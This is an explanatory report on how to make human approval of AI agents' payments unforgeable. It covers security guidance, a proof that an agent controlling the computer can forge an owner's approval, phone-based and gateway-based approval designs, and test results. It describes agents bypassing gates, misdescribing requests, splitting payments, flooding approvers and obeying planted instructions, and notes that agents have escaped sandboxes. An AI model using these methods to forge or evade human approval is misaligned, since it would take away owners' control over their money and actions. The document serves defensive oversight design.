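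The Amazon case is harder to interpret because the company disputes much of the reporting. In March 2026 its retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout and pricing. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the problems. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the later one did not. Amazon responded that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

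If Amazon's account is right, the agent's advice reached the website only through an engineer, and the agent did not bypass an approval step. On that account, the failure arose because the engineer relied on the advice and because of problems in the documentation behind it. The public accounts do not specify which approvals the change needed before it went live.

They also conflict about what Amazon did next. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop and acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established. But Roytburg reports that Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Friction could mean a second reviewer, a waiting period or an automated test, so the note does not show that Amazon tightened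 human sign-off. An extra signature might not have prevented the failure if the second engineer had trusted the same wiki. Replit could fix its problem by enforcing the rule where it is harder to bypass, but that would do little when the approver has bad information.

### What the security guidance asks for

Joint guidance from six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before an agent carries them out. Examples include system resets, network egress (traffic leaving an organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records. The guidance also recommends quarantining requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved them. It advises organisations to classify other actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

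The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. This excludes an owner's instruction to "ask me when a payment looks unusual", because the agent would then decide whether the owner heard about the payment at all.

Besides human approval, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent the fewest privileges its task allows and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. The agent should be unable to change its own privileges or write to the logs, and the system should check its authority at each request. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains the same access, alters contracts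 and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because the actions carry the agent's identity. If an agent's own credentials can approve payments, no technical control enforces a rule that the owner must approve them.

The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would bar our agent from making 5,000-dollar payments, even with the owner's signature. But the agencies also describe how to handle high-stakes actions, with approval from several agents as well as a person, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

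MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, has an entry on human approval that PromptRiskDB reproduces. The entry says the amount of oversight should depend on the consequences of the task. Minor, repetitive tasks may need very little, while systems with significant consequences may need approval from several people in different organisations. Other tools, such as audit agents, can help, but a person should make the final decision. PromptRiskDB labels the entry as technical, although it refers to "Human In-the-Loop policies" and a staff rule could satisfy much of it.

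OWASP is more specific about the mechanism. Before deployment, an organisation should assign each type of action to one of four tiers:

- The agent acts alone.
- The user receives a notice and can cancel.
- The user must actively approve, with enough context to judge.
- The agent cannot start unless a person initiates the task.

The owner's rule needs at least active approval, since with only a cancel button a payment would go through while the owner is asleep. For high-risk actions, OWASP adds an approval token that is valid only for one exact action. For critical actions, it also calls for approvers from different roles, chosen by policy rather than by the agent. If the system that evaluates the rules is unreachable, the action should not proceed.

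It also warns that gates can weaken without anyone deciding to remove them. When there is pressure to work faster, a system may start approving "low-risk" changes automatically, and that category may later grow to include high-impact actions. An organisation that tests its gate only at launch would miss this.

### What a protocol cannot enforce

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a client on the agent's side to a server that offers tools, such as one for sending payments. MCP's *Tools* (2026) states that a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason, while MUST marks a requirement. Servers MUST validate what they receive and control access. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the tool's inputs before sending them. The protocol does not mandate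 a particular way to involve the user, so a client that never asks anyone could still claim to follow it.

Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier revision, puts user consent and control first among its security principles. But the project's documentation states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", a sentence cited in the US National Security Agency's security review, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). This limit exists because a protocol defines the messages between client and server, and an ordinary request to run a tool looks the same to the server whether or not a person clicked "allow".

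The NSA also found that servers can often change what they do after a user has approved them, without asking for approval again, so a payment tool that the owner approved in March may behave differently in June. In one demonstration, researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it with a harmful instruction after its second use. The client exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or asking for approval.

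A harness that uses a tool's own description to decide when to ask for approval would have the same weakness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It is safer for the payment service itself to require the owner's approval, which MCP allows.

### From "large payments" to accounts and amounts

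Wherever the approval gate is placed, its software needs a rule it can evaluate. An instruction like "no sensitive changes" has to be translated into the file paths, account numbers and amounts that computers handle. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a draft design for governing agents, give the example of a request to "investigate the failed deployment". The request may lead an agent to read files, start processes, open network connections, use credentials and change configurations, and none of these operations is labelled as sensitive.

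A rule like "Change nothing in the live database" is easy to enforce by removing one write permission. "No sensitive changes" is harder because somebody has to list what is sensitive, perhaps the folders that hold passwords, the tables with customer data and the accounts with administrator rights. Anything missing from the list is unprotected, including files created later. OWASP recommends the opposite default, where an agent has only the permissions someone has explicitly granted it. This protects whatever the list would miss, but it produces more refusals and more requests for the owner to answer.

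For the payment, suppose the owner's rule is "ask me before any large payment". An obvious translation is to hold every transfer above 5,000 dollars, but our invoice is for exactly 5,000 and would go straight through. A more careful version would need to define each part of the sentence:

- **"Large"** means 5,000 dollars or more, or the equivalent in another currency. It includes smaller payments to the same payee that reach this total within 30 days.
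- **"Payment"** covers transfers, card charges and direct debits, as well as scheduled payments at the moment the agent sets them up.
- **"Any"** includes payments of every size to an account that the company has not paid before.
- **"Me"** means the owner's registered phone, or a named deputy's when the owner is away.
- **"Before"** means that the payment lapses if nobody answers within two days.

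The 30-day total is needed because an agent, or an attacker directing it, could split one bill into five payments of $1,000. OWASP recommends keeping a running record of each session to catch steps that are acceptable individually but add up to a violation. This takes only addition for money but is much harder for information, because an agent might combine several harmless facts into a confidential one. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found none that limits an agent's cumulative use of information to what its task requires.

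No single system can enforce the whole rule. The bank can check transfers and new payees, but a card issuer may have to handle card charges. If the agent can edit supplier records in the accounting software, it could replace a supplier's account number, and an employee might later unknowingly pay the wrong account. The accounting software therefore also needs to require human approval for changes to bank details.

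Even a complete translation only approximates what the owner cares about. A duplicate invoice for 1,200 dollars from a regular supplier doesn't trigger an approval request unless it brings the 30-day total to 5,000, while the rent triggers one every month. Lowering the threshold would catch more mistakes but also produce more requests, which may make the owner less attentive to each one.

A model could do the translating, and OWASP describes mechanisms that infer an agent's permissions from the user's request, but the company must then trust the model's interpretation. Surapani and colleagues consider it an open problem to express a task in a form that a service can check without trusting the model that wrote it. In their example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent finds one for 847 dollars, and its permission allows it to spend up to 1,500 dollars,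 a figure that wasn't in the user's request. The payment service can compare the two numbers, but it can't determine from them whether the flight was the cheapest.

A standing rule is easier to get right than a one-off task because the owner can review it before the agent opens any invoices. A model could draft the rule, and the owner could correct it and test it on last year's payments to see how many approvals to expect each month and which payments would have gone out without approval. The owner could then lock the rule so the agent can't change it.

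## Can a system prove that a person, and not the AI, gave the approval?

When the bank holds the 5,000-dollar payment and receives a reply approving it, it has to know whether the owner or the agent sent the reply. If the owner approves by clicking a button on the agent's computer, or by typing in a passcode from an inbox the agent can read, the agent could do the same and the bank couldn't tell the difference. Breckenridge and colleagues tested existing gates and found that planted text could lead agents built on many current models to bypass them.

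They then worked out what a gate would need in order to withstand any agent, whatever its model or tools. They call such a gate inalienable human-in-the-loop, or I-HITL, because nobody can remove the human's approval from it.

### The parties and the two properties

The basic model has three parties. The human is the owner in our example. The platform is the computer the agent runs on, including its screen and keyboard, and the agent controls all of it. The service is the bank, which is honest and carries out exactly what the owner approves. The owner can reach the bank only through the platform, unless a trusted entity, such as a phone, joins as a fourth party.

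The assumption that the agent controls the whole computer is harsh, and the attacks in the tests succeeded without it. Breckenridge and colleagues defend it by pointing out that agents have already escaped restricted environments, and that language models can find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The assumption also removes the need to predict every way an agent could combine its tools.

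An I-HITL protocol has an enrolment stage, in which the bank obtains the means to check later approvals, and an approval stage for each action. It must have two properties:

- **Completeness:** if everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the owner approves, the bank accepts the approval.
- **Approval-binding:** the bank accepts an approval for an action only if the owner saw a request for that action and approved it. This must hold even if the agent interferes with enrolment and starts as many approval requests as it likes.

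Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a bank can be approval-binding by rejecting every payment or complete by accepting every one. Completeness is also a fairly weak guarantee, because it covers only cases without interference. In this model the agent can delay or drop any message, so it can always block a payment that the owner wants. That is tolerable for an invoice, but the protocol would be a poor choice for an emergency stop, because the agent could keep the machine running by blocking the message.

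### Why the agent's own computer is not enough

Breckenridge and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that no protocol can have both properties if every message between the owner and the service passes through the agent's platform. Their proof shows how the agent can impersonate the owner. Any protocol must specify how the owner responds to a request, so the agent can run a private copy of that procedure. When the bank asks about the payment, the agent gives the request to the copy and sets the copy's answer to yes. The copy produces the message the owner would have sent to approve the payment, and the agent forwards it.

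The bank receives exactly the messages it would receive in an honest approval. A complete protocol must accept an honest approval, so the bank accepts these messages too. But the owner never saw the request, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

The argument works because the owner starts without a secret and learns only what arrives through the platform, so the owner contributes nothing that the agent lacks. Extra ability would not help, and the theorem would hold even if the owner could compute digital signatures in their head.

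Breckenridge and colleagues call the result straightforward. They adapted the argument from earlier work on online banking and internet voting. In *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) determined when a person at a compromised computer can communicate securely with a remote server. They found that the person generally needs a trusted device, which could be as simple as a printed sheet of codes.

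Basin and colleagues show that secrets shared in advance, such as passwords, make secure communication possible without a device, but each works only once, because typing it reveals it to the computer. They add that people would normally read such secrets off a code sheet, which their model already counts as a device. The agent could also misuse a memorised word for "yes" by showing the owner a 50-dollar bill, waiting for the word, and using it to release the 5,000 dollars.

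A permission prompt on the agent's computer can still stop an agent that has merely misread an invoice. But the bank can't treat a click on that prompt as proof that the owner approved.

### What a trusted entity must provide

A phone or other trusted entity helps only if the agent can't impersonate it or the person using it. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore classify each channel (a one-way link between two parties) by what the agent can do on it. On an authentic channel, the agent can read messages but can't alter or insert any. On a confidential channel, it can't read messages but can insert its own. A secure channel has both protections, and an insecure channel has neither.

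Theorem 7 gives the exact condition. A protocol that is both complete and approval-binding exists if and only if the trusted entity has a suitable link on each side:

- **With the human:** the trusted entity can send the human messages that the agent can't read, or the human can send the trusted entity messages that the agent can't forge.
- **With the service:** the service can send the trusted entity messages that the agent can't read, or the trusted entity can send the service messages that the agent can't forge.

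If the link between owner and phone fails this condition, the agent can read the phone's prompt and forge the owner's answer. If the link between phone and bank fails, the agent can run an imitation phone in software, and the bank will enrol it. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient by constructing two enrolment methods and two approval methods, and showing that either enrolment method works with either approval method. One unforgeable channel on each side is enough, so the payment details don't have to be kept secret from the agent.

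Basin and colleagues assumed that the device's channels were secure and allowed the device to share keys with the server beforehand. These assumptions suit a card reader that a bank sends to its customers. I-HITL assumes no shared keys, so the bank must first establish that it is dealing with a real phone.

### Enrolling a phone and approving the payment

Enrolment takes place once, before the agent orders any payments:

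1. The bank sends the phone a fresh random number, called a challenge.
2. The phone generates a pair of keys in its secure hardware. The private key, which makes signatures, stays there. The public key, which checks them, can go to anyone.
3. The phone sends the bank the public key with a certificate showing that genuine hardware generated the pair in response to this challenge.
4. The bank checks the certificate against the manufacturer's published key and stores the phone's public key with the owner's account.

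When the agent orders the payment, approval proceeds as follows:

1. The bank holds the payment and writes a message stating the amount, the payee and the account number.
2. The message reaches the phone, possibly through the agent's computer, and the phone displays it.
3. The owner reads the message and confirms with a fingerprint.
4. The phone signs the exact text that it displayed.
5. The signature travels back to the bank, which checks it against the stored public key and releases the payment.

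The agent gains nothing by relaying these messages. If it changes the account number before the message reaches the phone, the owner sees the changed number, and a signature on that text will not match the payment the bank is holding. The protocol does not by itself stop the agent from reusing a signature for a second, identical payment. Breckenridge and colleagues leave it to the service to prevent this, which it can do by putting a unique number in each message.

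In the alternative method, the owner types the approval into the agent's own computer. The trusted entity displays the payment and a fresh random code on a screen that the agent can't read, then signs the payment once it receives the code. The agent sees the code as the owner types it, but the code is valid only for the payment the owner has just approved.

The proof does not establish whose phone was enrolled, because the certificate shows only that the key belongs to a genuine phone. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the phone is linked to a particular person during setup, and suggest doing this in a session that the owner logged in to before the agent gained control of the computer. If a bank would enrol a new phone based on an email alone, an agent with access to the owner's inbox could ask it to enrol an attacker's phone.

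### Attested keys, and the weak and strong guarantees

The certificate in the third enrolment step is an attestation, a signed statement about where a key was generated and how the device restricts its use. Without one, the bank couldn't tell whether a public key came from a phone or from a program on the agent's computer. Ledger's hardware wallets for cryptocurrency generate a key pair internally and sign the public key with an existing device key. Apps on the device can request signatures but can't read the private attestation key.

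The bank also needs to know whether the private key can leave the device. Many cryptocurrency wallets let users copy out a recovery phrase so they can rebuild the key if they lose the device. A user could give the same phrase to an agent. Breckenridge and colleagues call a key "encumbered" if the human has no way to let the agent impersonate the device. This is slightly stricter than being non-extractable, because a system might keep its keys locked in hardware but still let the user register a second device that the agent controls.

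The guarantee has two forms, and these properties determine which one a key can support. Weak I-HITL holds if the human is honest, uses the device as intended and keeps its secrets. Strong I-HITL holds even if the human tries to hand approval to the agent. An attested key that the user can extract supports only the weak form, while an attested, encumbered key can support the strong form. Without attestation, the bank cannot verify either form.

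The strong form matters most when the service has reason to distrust the approver, such as a clerk who would like the agent to clear the whole invoice queue. An owner protecting their own money has little reason to cheat, but the strong form also protects an honest owner whom an agent talks into revealing a recovery phrase.

A signature from a protected key does not prove that a person approved the request. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) point out in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that keeping a key in hardware prevents theft, but if an agent can call the key as a tool, the hardware can't distinguish the owner's request from one planted in an email. Their design therefore asks a person about any request that the operator did not commit to in advance.

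If the owner approves by pressing a button or giving a fingerprint, the device also needs an input that the agent can't operate and a display on which the agent can't show a false request. A button press doesn't identify the request being approved, so an agent that controls the screen can show the owner a harmless request and use the press to approve a different one.

### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues classified common devices by the strongest guarantee a service could verify. The table gives each classification and the main reason for it.

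| Device | Guarantee | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad | Strong | It displays the action itself, and its attested key can't leave it |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex and Stax wallets | Strong, with a purpose-built app | They have their own screens and inputs, and keys certified by Ledger |
| Countersign app on an Android phone | Strong | The service can verify the key, the app and the operating system |
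| Countersign app on an iPhone | Strong if the operating system is intact | The service can't verify the operating system |
| Handheld bank card reader | Weak | The owner can leave the card in a reader connected to the agent's computer and share the PIN |
| Security key without a screen, such as a YubiKey | Neither | The agent's computer describes what the button press approves |
| World app, which verifies that its user is a unique human | Neither | Software can imitate the screen tap, and the proof does not cover the text shown |
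| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Neither | The service gets no evidence that a genuine phone holds the key |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Neither | The agent can read the secret during set-up and generate codes itself |
| Passcode by text message or email | Neither | The agent may be able to read the code |

Some of these devices fail because their makers designed them for a different purpose. A security key is meant to show a website who is logging in, and it needs no screen because the user already knows which site they want. Push-approval apps come closer to qualifying. A service could obtain the strong guarantee on Android if it trusted Duo to check the phones, show the right text and report answers honestly, but it could not verify any of this itself or prove it to a third party.

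A small company may already have a qualifying device, the card reader its bank supplied. To approve the payment, the owner enters the PIN and transaction details on the reader, then types the resulting code into the computer. This gives the owner weak I-HITL, but the code is poor evidence in a dispute with the bank because the bank holds the same secret key as the card and could have computed the code itself.

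Ledger does already sell its devices as a safeguard for agents. SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) reports that the toolkit lets agents draft cryptocurrency transactions but requires confirmation on a Ledger device before any funds move. This protects the owner's funds if the agent goes wrong, but it does not give an outside service the evidence that I-HITL needs. Breckenridge and colleagues found that no app Ledger had shipped could provide that evidence, so they had to write their own.

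### How Countersign works

Countersign is their prototype, with versions for Android, the iPhone and Ledger wallets. It follows the enrolment and approval steps described above. The team tested it from end to end on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex. Its core logic is about 1,000 lines of code for the service and about 150 for each app, few enough for an expert to examine completely. But the phone versions also depend on the phone's operating system, which is far too large to examine that way.

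On Android, the service checks at enrolment that secure hardware holds the key, that the genuine Countersign app created it, and that each use requires a fingerprint or similar biometric check. With every approval, it also requests a new check from Google on whether the app and operating system are unmodified. The app stops other apps from drawing over the approval screen. The fingerprint sensor sends its output to the secure hardware rather than to the operating system, so the agent can't fake a fingerprint in software.

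The secure hardware can verify that a fingerprint matched but not what was on the screen. An attacker who had taken over the operating system could therefore show the owner one payment while the phone signed another. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a former Android feature that addressed this problem, a confirmation screen that runs in a protected part of the processor and can attest to the user's approval even if the operating system is compromised. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, Google deprecated the feature because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. They want phone makers to bring it back.

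The iPhone version depends more on trust. Apple's attestation does not show whether someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, and the service has to rely on the app's report that each signature requires a biometric check. The Ledger version avoids these problems because the device has its own screen and the agent can't run code on it, but the owner has to buy one.

All the versions rely on a manufacturer to certify genuine devices. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a separate, still unbuilt design for hardware-backed agent approvals, also relies on one. It also raises a privacy concern, since different services could use a device's attestations to recognise the same device.

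Countersign has no way to recover a lost key by design, because a backup that the owner could copy would reduce the guarantee to the weak form. An owner who loses the phone has to enrol a new one before the payment can proceed.

### What the proof does not cover

The service still has to decide which actions need approval and build the protocol into its own systems. To protect files on the owner's computer, someone would have to put them behind a separate local service that the agent can't control.

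Sequences of actions are another omission. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could cause harm by reordering individually harmless requests, since it can delay some approvals and let others through. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines the related problem of permitted steps that add up to something the user forbade.

The model also assumes that the service carries out the approved action faithfully, which real software sometimes fails to do. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four publicly available workflows carried out protected actions after a person had rejected them.

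The proof also does not cover whether the owner reads or understands the request. The formal model treats approval as a single yes or no.

Physical tampering is outside the model as well. Breckenridge and colleagues concede that a determined person could attach sensors and a mechanical actuator to let an agent read the screen and press the button. A fingerprint requirement would make this harder. Someone could also attack the chip. Ledger says in its documentation that extracting the private key from one of its devices is "theoretically possible" but would take extensive time and resources.

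### What the strong form offers regulators

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight but does not specify what evidence would prove it took place. Breckenridge and colleagues propose that strong I-HITL could provide some of this evidence. A log entry stating that a clerk approved a payment is only as reliable as the software that wrote it, and the clerk can always blame the agent. An outside auditor can check a strong I-HITL signature, which rules out both that the agent produced the approval and that the clerk gave it the means to do so.

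Strong I-HITL is probably best suited to the act's two-person rule for biometric matches. Software could confirm a match from two user accounts, but signatures from two enrolled devices would prove that a human had approved the match on each device.

The auditor would also need to know who the two people were. I-HITL proves that a human approved, but not which one, and an official could lend an enrolled device to a colleague. Breckenridge and colleagues note that only a biometric check on every approval would prevent this. Countersign's fingerprint requirement helps, but a phone can store more than one person's fingerprints, so the organisation still has to control whose prints are on it.

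Others have proposed ways to record such approvals. *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) proposes attaching evidence of a named person's authorisation to the record of an agent's action. *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), which is unrelated to the Countersign prototype, proposes a protocol for human authorisations that others can verify afterwards. Both are individual drafts that the IETF, the internet's main standards body, has not endorsed.

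Even a record with a name attached would satisfy only part of the law. Breckenridge and colleagues say that their signatures are not evidence of "due attention". Under the UK's test of "meaningful human involvement", an employer could use the signatures to prove that a manager was involved in a decision, but would need other evidence that the involvement was meaningful.

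## Can a system ensure that what was approved is what is carried out?

A signature from the owner's phone proves that a person approved something. The bank must also ensure that it pays the amount and account the owner saw. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires this through a rule called dynamic linking. A bank that applies strong authentication to a remote payment must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee, and the bank may accept it only once. If our company banked in the EU, an agent that obtained a code for a 50-dollar bill could not use it to pay the 5,000-dollar invoice.

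For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the listed payees. Read literally, this would let an agent change how much each payee receives as long as the total stayed the same. The regulation also lets banks skip strong authentication in some cases, including payments to payees on a list the customer approved earlier and payments through corporate systems that the authorities consider equally secure. A 5,000-dollar payment to a regular supplier could qualify, so an owner who relies on the rule should ask the bank which exemptions it uses.

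Dynamic linking builds on an older principle of digital signing, "what you see is what you sign". A signature commits the signer to whatever data the device processed, so it offers little protection if someone else controls what the screen shows. The regulation therefore requires banks to protect the information displayed to the payer as well as the code. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) points to hardware wallets as another application of the principle. With AI agents, the untrusted party often writes the approval request.

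### One criterion and seven properties

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, turn these ideas into a criterion for agents. An approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if it commits to exactly the action that the system executes. The first condition is the reason for a trusted entity outside the agent's reach. Kodathala and colleagues divide the criterion into seven properties:

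- **Agent independence:** nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer, cover up or replay the approval.
- **Effect binding:** the owner's signature covers the exact action that the system executes.
- **Single use:** each approval expires, and causes at most one execution.
- **Trusted display:** trusted code produces everything the owner sees from the action itself, except for one area labelled as the agent's explanation. Different actions must also look different.
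- **Non-repudiation:** an outsider who has only the owner's public key can verify what the owner's device signed.
- **Scope integrity:** a standing permission covers only actions that match every detail the owner approved, apart from details that the owner explicitly left open within a limit.
- **Flood resistance:** the agent cannot win approval by sending so many requests that one gets through.

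Many familiar approval methods have only some of these properties. A one-time passcode can expire after a minute and still lack effect binding, because it contains nothing about the payment it unlocks. A request on the owner's phone lacks a trusted display if the agent wrote the text, because the owner would be approving the agent's description of the payment.

### The payment from request to execution

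Kodathala and colleagues built a reference system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), to provide all seven properties. It relies on a gateway, a program on a separate computer that handles every consequential action. The gateway holds the credentials for the bank, and the agent holds only a token for talking to the gateway. Our payment would proceed as follows:

1. The agent asks the gateway to pay the supplier 5,000 dollars, and may add an explanation.
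2. The gateway rewrites the request in a fixed form, called an effect descriptor. This lists the tool, the type of action, every detail of the payment, all recipients and an expiry time, but not the agent's explanation.
3. The gateway computes a digest of the descriptor, *h* = H(descriptor), where H is the hash function SHA-256. The digest works like a fingerprint. Changing the amount or account number changes it, and nobody knows a practical way to find two descriptors that share one.
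4. The gateway checks its policy, which can allow the action, deny it or require approval. If the payment needs approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The owner's phone opens a page directly from the gateway. The page shows a card that the gateway generated from the descriptor.
6. The owner confirms, and a passkey on the phone signs *c* = H(*tag*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*). A passkey is a key that people normally use to log in to websites. Here *tag* is a fixed label for this kind of approval, *id* is the reference number, *n* is a random number used once, and *g* is the digest of any standing permission the owner grants at the same time.
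7. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored descriptor. If the agent resubmits the payment with different details, the gateway refuses.

Computers can write the same payment in several ways, so without the fixed form, two identical payments might produce different digests, or two programs might interpret one request differently. ASU therefore declares which details each tool accepts and rejects any others. A request can contain only one amount and one currency.

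The card follows similarly strict rules. Its title names every recipient, and it makes invisible characters visible. Labels the agent chose appear separately from the gateway's own. The agent's explanation is at the bottom, collapsed and marked as untrusted.

An owner who expects similar payments can tick "allow similar". The gateway then turns the approved payment into a standing permission with a fixed recipient and account, a maximum amount, a limited number of uses and an expiry time. AWS gives similar advice and warns that approving all future operations of a type would "effectively remove human oversight" of them.

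In this arrangement, the gateway checks the approval instead of the bank, so the gateway must be the agent's only route to the account. Kodathala and colleagues exclude other routes from their analysis. ASU also has a mode in which the gateway issues a short-lived token for one digest and the service checks the token itself. That mode would make the payment safer if the bank supported it.

### Three assumptions behind the proofs

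Kodathala and colleagues analysed the design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. In their model the agent chooses every request, sees everything the gateway returns and can send the gateway any message. They tested 53 statements about ASU and several deliberately weakened designs, and Tamarin confirmed the ones they expected to be true and refuted the ones they expected to be false. For ASU, it proved that the gateway executes an action under an approval only if the person approved that action beforehand. This result depends on three assumptions, and the team removed each in turn to see what would fail:

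- **The person decides from the trusted display.** Otherwise the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice, and the person may believe the description. The signature still correctly identifies the payment of 500.
- **Enrolment is closed.** Only the person who holds the device may register the first key for an account. Otherwise an agent could register its own key and approve its own requests. The proofs of effect binding and non-repudiation both fail.
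- **The display is honest.** The page must show the same action that it asks the phone to sign. Otherwise the owner could see one payment and sign another. An outsider could still verify which digest the phone signed, but not that the owner had seen the corresponding payment.

If the first or third assumption fails, the signature becomes evidence against an owner who was deceived. The display assumption is also more demanding here than in Countersign, the phone app described earlier, which signs the text it displays. A passkey signs a value it cannot display, so the owner depends on the gateway's web page to show what they are approving.

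The guarantee that each approval works only once depends on none of the three assumptions. The weakened designs also failed where expected. For example, replacing the passkey with a secret key shared by the owner and gateway broke only non-repudiation.

### What binding and display achieved in tests

Kodathala and colleagues simulated human approvers using programs with assumed behaviour, so no people took part in the experiments. They separately tested language models as automated checks. They ran the same gateway in nine modes that left out different properties, to attribute differences in the results to those properties.

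Effect binding gave the clearest results. The team ran 27,108 trials across 28 scripted scenarios in which an attacker fully controlled the agent. In four scenarios the harm came after approval, for example when the agent changed the action's details or reused the approval. These attacks always succeeded when the approval covered only a session or run, but never against ASU. The team expected this because ASU executes only the stored action, which the agent cannot change.

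A trusted display addresses a different problem, an agent that misdescribes its request before anyone approves it. The team tested this on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with planted instructions. In 609 combinations, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the planted action. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the card showed the agent's own description, and 3% with the trusted display. The remaining successes were actions that the policy allowed without approval.

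The simulated approver in that comparison noticed every visible difference from the user's task, which no person could do. When the simulated approver instead believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on screen, the attack succeeded 54% of the time, even with the trusted display. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. An owner who tends to skim would probably be safer without the explanation.

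The team also tested a display that showed only the payee and the amount, the two details that dynamic linking covers. With a simulated approver who sometimes missed differences, 20% of attacks succeeded with this display and 6% with the full card. Payee and amount are most of what matters in a bank transfer, but an email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient.

The trusted display helped language models even more. Fifteen models from nine vendors judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the card. In one example, a user asked the agent to email a report to the boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, and all 15 refused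 it when they saw the card, which listed the outsider. A company that uses a second model as an automated check should therefore show it the actual request, because the first model's description may leave out the detail that makes the request harmful.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they judged from the description. Most of these refusals resulted from placeholder text used in the test instead of real messages. The models cited the placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholder does not explain the improvement on harmful requests, because the models would have caught 92% even if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss. Unlike the simulated approver who believed the agent, the models did about equally well with and without the agent's explanation.

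The phone had no measurable advantage over a trusted display on the agent's own computer. The display performed as well in 137 of 140 scenario comparisons, and the three differences came from standing permissions. But no experiment let the attacker control that computer's display, so none tested the case in which a phone could help. Irshad and colleagues also kept approval on one machine, by showing the real pending action in the browser's own frame and checking it again just before execution. In 24 scenarios with several models, again with a simulated person, this reduced attack success from between 68% and 100% to zero, while 78% of legitimate tasks finished. Neither result contradicts the theorem of Breckenridge and colleagues, which assumes that the agent controls the whole computer. An owner who runs the agent in a well-isolated environment can reasonably keep approval on the same machine,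 unless an outsider will later need proof of the approval.

Without limits, flooding the simulated approver with requests always led it to accept a harmful one. ASU's limits include one pending request per session and a lockout after three refusals, but floods still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Each request that gets through is another chance for the approver to make a mistake.

Asking approvers less often might help, but only if the system still asks about the right things. The team simulated approvers who became more likely to say yes with each request. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything, 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, and 62% when it never asked. The ranking of these three approaches changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so a company can't use these figures to determine how many requests its own staff could handle.

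### What agent frameworks provide by default

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes, the software frameworks developers use to build harnesses. They ran nine with a stand-in for the model, so that the results would not depend on a model's behaviour, and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They did not test proprietary coding agents such as Claude Code or Cursor. The table gives the results for the properties they could measure with each runtime's documented approval feature.

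| Runtime | Effect binding | Single use | Flood limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Only within a run | No |
| LangGraph | No | Only within a run | No |
| Google ADK | Partly | Only within a run | No |
| Agno | No | Only within a run | No |
| Pydantic AI | No | Only within a run | No |
| CrewAI, approval hook | No, but low severity | Yes | Not tested |
| AutoGen, code approval | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
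| MCP Python SDK | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| OpenClaw, code review only | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| smolagents | No approval feature | No approval feature | No approval feature |

"Only within a run" means that an approval could take effect again if someone restored the run to an earlier state, because the approval had no expiry or unique number of its own. Our company could then pay the supplier twice. Agno's lack of effect binding was already public for versions up to 3.0.9, and the team also found it in 3.1.3, the newest release they tested.

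The MCP result shows why effect binding also needs a trusted display. The server keeps the payment details, so they can't change after the user answers, but it also writes the question, which MCP passes on unchanged. In the test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions. MCP's specification calls for a separate web page for sensitive interactions, which would avoid this form of the problem.

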